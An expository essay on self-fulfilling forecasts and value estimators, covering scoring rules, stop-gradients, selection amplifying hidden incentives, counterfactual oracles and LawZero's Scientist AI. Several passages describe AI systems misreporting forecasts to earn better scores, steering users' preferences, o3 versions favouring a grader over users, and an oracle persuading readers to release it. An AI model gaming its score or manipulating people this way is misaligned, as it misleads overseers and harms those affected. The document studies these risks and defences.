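When an estimator rates several plans, the agent carries out only one. If the estimates affect which plan the agent chooses but not the value of any plan, each plan has one correct estimate, and fixed points cause no difficulty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that the incentive to misreport remains even then.

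One of their examples fits the warehouse. Suppose 50% of parcels sent through the bay arrive on time, compared with 25% of those sent through the gate, and the robot takes the route with the higher estimate. If both estimates are correct, it uses the bay and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the estimator instead rates the bay at 0.2 and the gate at 0.25, the robot uses the gate and the expected squared error is 0.1875. The estimate for the bay is wrong, but the robot never uses the bay and so never gets the data that would correct it.

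In that example, at least the estimate for the chosen route is right. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even this if forecasts may influence the choice in any way. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot on the less predictable route whenever the estimates are roughly correct. Being wrong about both routes can then earn a better score than being right. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes the same conflict between a decision maker and an adviser that optimizes accuracy, and removes the incentive to be wrong by having several advisers compete.

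### Blocking the gradient through the world

Training does not always find the estimate with the lowest error. Most machine learning lowers the loss in small gradient steps instead of comparing every possible estimate. If v increases slightly, the expected error in the warehouse changes at a rate with two parts:

- 2(v − g(v)) = v − 0.4 is the change that would occur if the probability of a punctual parcel stayed the same.
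- g′(v)(1 − 2v) = 0.5 − v is the change that occurs because the estimate alters that probability.

The sum is 0.1 for every v, so descent on the full expected error lowers the estimate until it reaches 0. If the algorithm uses only v − 0.4, it moves the estimate toward 0.4 and stops there.

The operation that removes the other part is a stop-gradient, which passes a number on unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when calculating the gradient. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) shows that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a report has the best expected score with its consequences held fixed exactly when it is a fixed point. Small gradient steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of g there is below 1.

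In ordinary training on outcomes, nobody has to add the block. If the estimator reports 0.7 and the parcel arrives late, the algorithm computes the gradient of (v − 0)², treating the outcome as a constant. It has no formula for how the report affected the parcel, so it can't differentiate through that effect. Its average step is proportional to v − g(v).

An agent whose world model includes its own estimator can lose this protection. If the agent tunes its estimate by simulating the consequences, its world model contains a formula for g, and the software will differentiate through that formula unless someone blocks it. The agent settles at 0.4 with the block and at 0 without it. A more complete world model therefore lets the agent calculate the self-consistent estimate, but also lets it find an inaccurate estimate with a lower error.

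Treutlein and Hudson give two examples of other learning methods that respond to the full effect of a report, even without a formula for that effect. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, tries varied reports and makes those that earned high scores more likely. Reports near 0 earn higher scores in the warehouse, so the method's reports move toward 0. An algorithm that learns the average score of each possible report and picks the highest also ends up at 0. Training the same estimator with the same scoring rule can lead to 0.4 or 0, depending on how the algorithm uses the score.

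Training a model to predict old text or records doesn't reward it for influencing events, because its outputs can't change the data. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a model may learn to report what it believes without ever learning to steer events. But they warn that even a model trained with the right incentives may pursue a different objective on new questions.

Dividing influence over the outcome among many forecasters also brings reports close to a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson study a simplified prediction market in which each forecaster earns a score for its own report, but the weighted average of all reports affects the outcome. In the warehouse, a single estimator scored by squared error would report 0. Two with equal weight would each report 0.3, and fifty would each report about 0.398, because each hardly affects the average.

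A stop-gradient doesn't make learning favor good fixed points, so the bank run forecast can still end up at 0.9.

### Selecting among whole models

Besides using gradient steps, designers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results. Suppose two warehouses each handle 1,000 parcels, one with an estimate of 0 and the other with 0.4. The expected errors are 0.20 and 0.24, and the estimate of 0 will have the lower measured error about 99.9% of the time. Designers who copy the model with the lower error to both warehouses have selected for influence over deliveries, even if every gradient step in both warehouses pointed toward 0.4.

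Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference with very small models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve a model's performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm would not find that behavior even with unlimited training. They asked whether adding an outer loop of selection could reveal an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

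The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Their supervised test required a model to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0. Predicting 0 for both minimized the immediate error. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other lost all its randomness at the next step. A model could therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now.

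Their reinforcement learning test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by ½ but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect every time. Cooperation would show that training had rewarded the agent for its effect on later situations.

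Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Population-based training with large populations often did, especially when it selected at short intervals. The loss and the rewards were the same under both training methods.

Krueger and colleagues identified two causes of this cooperation. First, the outer loop can evaluate learners over a longer period than each gradient step does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized reward summed over a set number of steps, the agents again cooperated, but only if that number was greater than one. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its present reward tends to be higher. Selecting for present reward can therefore favor cooperative agents, which explains why population-based training could produce them even when it selected after every step.

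Correlation between consecutive moves misled Q-learning even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If the previous move were equally often cooperation or defection, it would value defecting at 0 and cooperating at −½. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives −½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating, which brings the two estimates closer together.

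Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which a small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click. Showing a type of article increased the user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The system could become more accurate by learning users' tastes, or by changing those tastes and driving away users who were hard to predict. In 20 paired trials, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the user base faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. The simulation always allowed such changes, so it shows how selection can amplify them but not how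 large they would be on a real news service.

Not every change of this kind is harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the collision, so its prediction turns out false, as intended. A designer who chose between versions of this system by predictive accuracy alone would reject the most useful ones.

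### Evidence from current models

Recent studies of language models test parts of this mechanism. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a model and its users as a two-sided system in which the model's answers influence what users ask next, within a conversation and in later ones. It cites an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which prompts changed over time, although less for individual users than for the whole population. This is evidence that deployed models can change their own inputs, but not that training rewards them for doing so.

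*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models act on beliefs about how they will be scored. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on synthetic documents that described conflicting preferences, such as those of its grader and those of its users or developers, then compared how the copies behaved on the same task. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Models explicitly trained to exploit flaws in their rewards became much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader.

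A model that follows its grader in this way might also misreport a forecast to improve its score, but the experiment didn't involve forecasts that change their own outcomes. To test this directly, researchers could describe the warehouse to a model, tell it that squared error will determine its score, and see whether it answers 0.4 or 0.

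## How a self-consistent estimate can be unsafe

A self-consistent estimate reached through training may still be harmful, as with the bank run forecast of 0.9. The condition g(v) = v compares a forecast with its own outcome and does not account for what would have happened under a different forecast. Designers who check only accuracy can therefore approve an estimator that does serious damage.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

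*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives an example from cancer care. Radiotherapy has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the end-stage patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors are less likely to live another six months. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

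Suppose the two groups are the same size. Among patients with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. A common measure of such a model is how often it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the hospital used to treat everyone, this measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the change. The model looks better because the patients with low forecasts now die more often.

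In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the measure sometimes rose by more than 0.1 even though the new policy harmed patients. The measure can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give effective drugs to the patients with the highest risk of a heart attack, they prevent some of the heart attacks the model predicted.

Comparing forecasts with actual survival rates would reveal the problem at first, since the model forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts match the actual rates both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. But retraining removes the mismatch. The retrained model forecasts 20%, the hospital still withholds treatment, and 20% survive. If the hospital treats only patients with forecasts above 50%, a 20%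 forecast is the only fixed point for this group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### How far a forecast can drift

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written a charity a check for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. The donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then writes a new check for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither the amount on the original check nor the size of the adjustment changes these results. A charity that always predicted the last gift would start at £1,000,000 and reach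 £0 after a million rounds.

The example works because the donor follows the prediction pound for pound. Let r be the outcome without any forecast, and suppose that announcing r changes the outcome by at most δ. If the slope of g is never steeper than L, any fixed point v* satisfies

|v* − r| ≤ |g(v*) − g(r)| + |g(r) − r| ≤ L|v* − r| + δ

If L is below 1, v* is within δ/(1 − L) of r. In Armstrong's example δ is £1 but L is 1, so there is no such limit. Suppose the donor gave the original £1,000,000 a weight of 1% and wrote a check for 0.99P + £10,000 − £1 after a prediction of P. The only accurate prediction would be £999,900. Armstrong's argument shows that self-consistency alone doesn't keep a forecast near what would otherwise have happened, but even a small dependence on independent facts can.

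Armstrong accepts that most donors have a fairly fixed amount in mind. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose an AI predicts that a company that makes £100,000 a year in profit will make none next year. The owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it, which makes the forecast true. If the AI predicts a profit of £10 million, the owner may stake everything on the one risky project that could earn that much. Armstrong also imagines a forecast whose digits spell "SUPERINT" when converted to letters, which leads the owner to build a superintelligence that delivers exactly the predicted profit.

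These reactions change abruptly with the forecast, so the bound above doesn't apply to them. They show that extreme self-confirming forecasts are possible, but not how common they are. Armstrong considers it unlikely that a predictor with a history of ordinary stock market forecasts would suddenly find one. He worries instead that even ordinary forecasts influence people a little, so a predictor could gradually learn to influence them more.

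### The Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters disagree about the behavior of a powerful system that learns by reducing its prediction errors. An intern argues that many questions have several self-fulfilling answers, so the system must have some way of selecting one. A mathematician replies that ordinary learning only moves outputs closer to past observations, and may cycle without ever finding a self-fulfilling answer. An economist compares the system to a prediction market. Demski later explained the worry behind this comparison, which is that anyone who earns credit for correcting a forecast also gains from making events more surprising.

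Demski meant the ending to suggest that none of these characters was right. The story proves nothing about real systems, but it shows the difference between whether a self-fulfilling answer exists and how one is selected. The intern and the mathematician both have a point. Retraining can oscillate forever, as it did in the crowded loading bay. When it settles, the starting estimate may determine which answer it reaches, as in the bank run example.

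### Predictors that do not model themselves

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a system won't look for self-fulfilling answers by default. He called it "dualist" because it treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. Its world model may include a machine that makes accurate predictions, but the system doesn't treat that machine specially. It also can't use a prediction as data while it is still working that prediction out.

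Finding a fixed point would take an extra step. A famous stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued might realize that publishing this opinion will lower the price, and look for a column that would still be true after people read it. A dualist system would skip this step and publish its first answer. John_Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of what could go wrong.

Evan Hubinger objected that training favors simple models. A system that models itself as a separate object has to store its way of making predictions twice, once to use it and once to describe it. A simpler system would use the same machinery for both. John_Maxwell replied that a system can have this machinery without recognizing it as an object in the world.

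Lukas Finnveden agreed that a system trained on fixed records would be largely dualist. But he argued that if the system makes live predictions and training scores them against what happens next, models that find fixed points will do better than dualist ones. John_Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design he had in mind.

Vanessa Kosoy described a case in which the system never considers its own influence. It predicts A or B at random according to its current beliefs. When it predicts B, B always happens, but when it predicts A, A happens only 99% of the time. If v is the share of predictions that are A, then A happens a share g(v) = 0.99v of the time, and the only fixed point is 0. The system therefore ends up always predicting B.

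How fast v shrinks depends on how the system learns. If it refitted v to a large new batch of data each round, v would halve in 69 rounds. Kosoy's system learns from its entire history, so v shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.01) after n predictions. Halving it then takes about 10³⁰ times as many predictions as the system has already made. The result is correct in the limit, but this system would never get close to that limit in practice.

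Bunthut, the commenter who won the prize, showed how a crude self-model could make itself true. Suppose the system believes that it always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive, and a low answer would make them switch to paper. The system predicts that it will give the low answer, concludes that the digital records will then be neglected, and so gives the low answer.

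John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several other ways to reach a fixed point without self-awareness.

- **Trust in another predictor.** A system may believe that some other machine's forecasts always come true. If it revises its story of the future until every part fits, it will tend to reject stories in which that machine is wrong. A self-fulfilling forecast is then among the most plausible stories left, though the search may not find it.
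- **Nested simulation.** A system may simulate a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until the innermost one crashes. Each level then forecasts the effect of the forecast one level down. With the warehouse map g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v and an innermost output of 0, the next levels give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. Ten levels up, the forecast is within 0.0004 of the fixed point at 0.4.
- **Repeated use.** People may ask the same question again and again, while the system takes their reaction to its last answer into account each time. Two systems that read each other's forecasts can approach a fixed point in the same way.

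The original argument holds for a system that learns from fixed records and makes a single forecast. If the system is used repeatedly, feedback can pass through people's reactions or another predictor, so removing the self-model isn't enough to stop it. An agent whose world model includes its own value estimator lacks even the limited protection that removing the self-model provides.

Designers also can't tell from the training objective whether a predictor will account for its own influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, considers a question-answering system that learns from historical records. The system's answers never affected those records, so both kinds of predictor can fit them equally well. They may behave differently only after deployment.

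In one of Rubi and Johannes's examples, forecasting an 80% chance of an event would make its probability 80%, and forecasting 30% would make it 30%. A predictor that maximizes its expected score would choose 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict, with an expected squared error of 0.16 rather than 0.21. A predictor that only reports its honest probabilities has no reason to prefer either forecast, so something else must determine which one it gives. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, since maximizing the score takes an extra calculation that doesn't improve the score in training. But they know of no training method that makes a predictor ignore all the consequences of its answers.

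### When a high estimate stops its own correction

In the previous examples, the outcomes at least confirmed the forecasts. A value estimator can also stay wrong, because its output can determine whether anyone checks it.

Suppose the loading bay route is worth 0.3 whatever the robot's estimate is. While the estimate is below 0.8, delivery records make up 20% of each training target and the estimator's own output makes up the rest, as in the earlier model with a constant share of outside evidence. Once the estimate reaches 0.8, the designers consider the route proven and stop recording deliveries. The estimator then trains only on its own output, and the update becomes

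v′ = 0.8v + 0.06 if v < 0.8, and v′ = v if v ≥ 0.8

An estimate of 0.79 falls to 0.69 after one update and to about 0.35 after ten. An estimate of 0.8 never changes.

Every estimate from 0.8 to 1 is therefore self-consistent, in the sense that training does not change it. If the robot's world model includes the estimator, the model will correctly predict that today's estimate of 0.9 will be the same next month. But the reaction map is g(v) = 0.3, so the estimate is too high by 0.6 as a forecast of deliveries.

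Planning makes this worse because the robot prefers routes with high estimates. Suppose it has ten routes, all worth 0.3, with random starting estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each estimate has a 20% chance of starting at 0.8 or above, so there is an 89% chance that at least one is stuck there. Training lowers the other estimates to about 0.3, and the robot then always chooses a stuck route, even if it also has a route that it correctly rates at 0.6. This is worse than an estimate that is too low and keeps the robot away from the evidence, because the robot acts on the error every day rather than only missing an opportunity.

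*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about incomplete data. If estimates satisfy the Bellman equation (the recursion for value) in every situation, they must be correct. But if the data leave out a situation that the agent can reach from the recorded ones, infinitely many wrong estimates also satisfy the equation on those data.

In the paper's simplest example, one situation leads to another and every reward is 0, but the data include only the first step. With γ = 0.9, estimates of 0.9 for the first situation and 1 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, since 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1, although both true values are 0. In standard test environments, training that directly minimized violations of the equation produced smaller violations but less accurate values than a method that held each target fixed, even with a million records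 of the agent's own behavior.

Language models that learn from their own answers, without outside evidence, can also become more consistent but less accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that receive a reward when an answer matches the majority of their own answers. After extended training, this reward suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed, because the models had learned to give matching answers whether or not they were correct.

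*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared training on imperfect outside evidence with training on none. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science even when up to 70% of the training problems had wrong answers. When majority votes replaced the answer key, only models with specialized math training improved. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for their own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

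Training on majority votes can still work, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. In the five models studied, majority votes changed the network in the same direction, on average, as correct answers did, to within measurement error. Less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question came from training on that question. The rest came from other questions in the same batch, so unrelated errors canceled out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. Even so, training on correct answers gave better final results.

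A value network may benefit in a similar way, since good data about one route can correct its estimate for another. But the robot's stuck estimates are all overestimates, and Wilson and colleagues found that errors in the same direction do not cancel.

### Five tests for a safe fixed point

A fixed point can be unsafe even if it is unique. Uniqueness means the estimator can't end up at a worse fixed point, but the only one may still be bad. In Armstrong's charity example, the only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing.

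Stability doesn't make an estimate safe either. Near a stable fixed point, estimates return after a small disturbance, so a bad forecast withstands noise as well as a good one does. Retraining would bring the bank run forecast back to 0.9 unless the newspaper lowered it below 0.6.

Requiring a grounding signal would rule out the uncorrected estimate of 0.9 for the loading bay, but not the retrained cancer forecast, because the deaths of untreated patients are real evidence that the forecast is correct.

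None of these properties depends on what anyone wants. Designers could instead judge the outcome by the utility function the agent had before the edit, as a realistic value function does. This test would reject the empty check, the bank run and the untreated patients, but it fails if the original utility function was bad.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories he values it at 100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the gains from converting him soon outweigh the initial loss. If it uses his starting preferences, it leaves him alone unless he already believes the theories. In that case it keeps showing them to him forever, although he would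 return to his earlier views if it stopped.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count. Each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't show which standard is right.

The remaining test is whether training or designers selected the estimate for its effects. If they didn't, there is one less incentive to steer events, but the estimate can still have bad effects by accident. Suppose the event with self-fulfilling forecasts of 80% and 30% is a factory closing. An honest predictor has no incentive to choose one forecast over the other, but it may settle on 80% because its initial estimate was close to that.

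Combining the tests helps but doesn't guarantee safety. The retrained cancer forecast is unique, stable and grounded in real outcomes, and nobody selected it for its effects. It fails only the test of whether its outcome is good by the earlier standard. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories, a forecast that he will value seeing more of them could pass all five tests.

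## Ways to choose a fixed point or remove the feedback

Retraining can settle on a harmful forecast before anyone notices. Designers can guard against this by changing what training rewards, who reads the forecast, or the form of the answer. Some designs prevent a forecast from influencing its outcome, while others allow this influence but control how the system picks one of several self-consistent answers. Researchers proposed most of these designs for systems that only answer questions, so they may not work for an estimator that steers a robot and continues to change during training.

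We can compare them by adding one detail to the warehouse example. As before, a robot with an estimate v reserves the loading bay with probability v, so g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v and the self-consistent estimate is 0.4. Now suppose that a robot with no estimate always reserves the bay, and that 70% of its parcels arrive on time.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure:

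- The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit.
- Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated judge waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
- In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the answer.

Because a hidden answer can't affect the outcome, the oracle maximizes its reward by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and knows an answer that would lead its readers to release it. The oracle still gets no reward for persuading them, because the reward is 0 whenever anyone reads its answer. This guarantee fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated judge.

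In a test of the design, a small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, a hidden prediction of 6 is correct, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

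Heitzig objects that such answers describe a world the reader is not in. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, and knew when asking that it would be. In the warehouse, the oracle would report 0.7. The robot would then reserve the bay 70% of the time, and only 55% of parcels would arrive on time.

The objection is weaker for warnings, such as the collision alert that works only if drivers brake. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out false.

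The design also restricts what people can ask. The judge needs a measurable outcome even when nobody has read the answer, so "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Training is also slow, because a system that hides 1% of answers gives the oracle one training example for every 100 questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers that designers consider safe. This prevents elaborate manipulation but not self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the design worst suited to questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

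Hiding the estimator's answers is harder when the robot uses them to choose its actions, because it still has to do something without an estimate. The judge then measures the robot's fallback behavior, so 0.7 is the value of always reserving the bay, not of following the estimates.

Hiding one estimate is also not enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if designers respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A robot that ignores Monday's estimate but follows a nearly identical one on Tuesday has the same problem. To measure a long-term value, designers would have to hide the estimates for the whole period. They would also have to keep the hidden estimates out of training until the outcome arrived, because an update based on them could change what the robot does in the meantime.

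*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant that hides the estimate only in the agent's planning model. This suits an agent whose world model already contains its estimator, and the robot never has to make a real delivery without an estimate. But the agent then relies on its model's predictions of what would happen without the estimate, and its ordinary deliveries don't test those predictions.

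### Making forecasters compete

A forecast usually affects the world through what someone does after reading it, so a decision maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. In the warehouse, these forecasts are 0.7 if the robot reserves the bay and 0.2 if it doesn't. Neither number depends on what the estimator reports, so the decision maker doesn't have to look for a fixed point. However, a single forecaster can still gain by reporting dishonestly to steer the robot to a more predictable route.

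Hudson removes a forecaster's incentive to steer the decision maker toward actions with predictable outcomes by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, measured on the action the decision maker takes, so the scores always add up to zero. A forecaster that steers the decision maker toward a more predictable action gains nothing, because the others' task becomes easier too.

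In the main version, an optimistic decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action.

The proof first shows that every forecaster has an expected score of 0 in equilibrium. A forecaster can guarantee an expected score of at least 0 by telling the truth about every action, since no rival can expect to be more accurate. The expected scores add up to 0, so if none is negative, they are all 0. Dishonest reports therefore can't be an equilibrium if some forecaster could expect to earn more than 0 by correcting its own reports.

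Suppose, as before, that 50% of parcels sent through the bay arrive on time, compared with 25% of those sent through the gate.

- **Both forecasters underrate the bay.** They rate the bay at 0.2 and the gate at 0.25, so the robot uses the gate. If one of them raises its forecast for the bay to 0.5, the optimistic robot switches to the bay. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so honesty earns 0.09.
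- **Both forecasters overrate the gate.** They rate it at 0.9. If one of them lowers its forecast to 0.25, the robot still believes the other and uses the gate. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.19 and its rival's is 0.61, so honesty earns 0.42.

Hudson also proves that, among methods that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring can give this guarantee, so incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

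Forecasts for actions that the decision maker doesn't take are never scored, so they can remain wrong. One remedy is to choose an action on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one. Honesty about every action is then the only equilibrium, but if the forecasters make even slight errors, the rule amounts to choosing at random. A more practical remedy is to randomize among actions that the decision maker finds acceptable. This rewards honesty about all of them and never requires a disastrous action.

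Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. To encourage manipulation, Hudson used a training algorithm that accounted for how each forecast affected the choice of action. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility leveled off early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's utility both kept improving.

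A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training two different forecasts from this model against each other removed more of the manipulation, and faster, than blocking the gradient through the decision maker's choice. These results come from a toy environment, and Hudson has not yet shown that they hold with real data.

In the warehouse, two value networks could compete, with the robot adopting the higher estimate for each route. The method could also help with edits. Under the edit rule with a cutoff, no single estimate came true, but separate forecasts of 0.8 for the speed edit and 0.2 for the care edit do. The designers can then choose the edit they prefer.

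The list of actions has to cover every way a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the meal. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the food could lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Similarly, if other drivers see the robot's estimates and crowd into the bay, a forecast for "the robot uses the bay" still affects the outcome it predicts.

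The theorem also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This assumption fails for value networks, and an optimistic robot will follow whichever network overestimates a route the most. Training can correct the error if the robot records the result. But if the networks learn mainly from their own later estimates, the target depends on the competing networks, and the proof doesn't apply.

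### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI, under development at the research organization LawZero, separates forecasting from decisions about how to use the forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument for its safety. The system's Predictor estimates probabilities, and its Scaffold, which is code that people can audit, selects which forecasts to release.

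The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of initial beliefs on those records. The records distinguish facts from claims, so a false statement on a website is recorded as the fact that someone made it. The aim is to keep the Predictor from imitating the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

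No training signal may depend on the consequences of releasing a forecast. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and choosing between versions of the Predictor by their error in use. In the two warehouses, that kind of selection favored the estimate of 0. Designers can add observed consequences to the records, but only for a later training run.

The Predictor treats a released forecast as an intervention, something set from outside. Designers can ask it how likely an event would be if the system released the forecast q. For the warehouse, a perfect Predictor would output 0.65 for q = 0.9 and 0.2 for q = 0. Its outputs therefore describe the reaction map g. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose a fixed point.

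The Scaffold makes that choice. It searches for a q that equals the Predictor's answer for q. If there are several, it chooses among them using criteria that people have written down and audited, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank run, it could then release 0.1 instead of 0.9. If there is no fixed point, as with the edit cutoff, it can release the q with the smallest gap between q and the Predictor's answer for q.

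The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no forecast. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The Predictor estimates this increase. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 20% without any forecast, and the limit is 1. Releasing a forecast of 90% would raise the probability to 90%, and the log-odds from −1.39 to 2.20. This increase of about 3.6 exceeds the limit, so the Scaffold withholds the forecast. Releasing a forecast of 10% would lower the log-odds, so that forecast passes.

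An obvious objection is that a capable system trained to reduce prediction errors may learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards this, because the records are already fixed. A dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident, and their main theorem limits the probability of this to the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss, and
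- the most that training can multiply that share.

If these numbers were one in a billion and 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its forecasts would raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit even with the Scaffold's check in place.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Nobody can calculate either one directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 messages each, all of which the Predictor misjudges as safe. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). They call this only an illustration, and the theorem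 doesn't assume independence. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could cause all 10,000 errors.

The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from a single bad forecast. A perfectly honest Predictor would confirm that a bank run forecast of 0.9 comes true. The Scaffold's criteria and people's choice of which harms to check protect against that forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also define disinterest mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its forecasts stay the same when someone relabels possible futures that its initial beliefs treat as interchangeable. In their example, a point on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true. A Predictor could therefore choose forecasts that steer the point toward +5. Swapping left and right turns +5 into −5, so an invariant Predictor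 can't favor one over the other. It could still steer the point toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

The symmetry requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. This symmetry is difficult to verify from the outside. The Predictor must also judge what would happen after forecasts it might never release. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's nontechnical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

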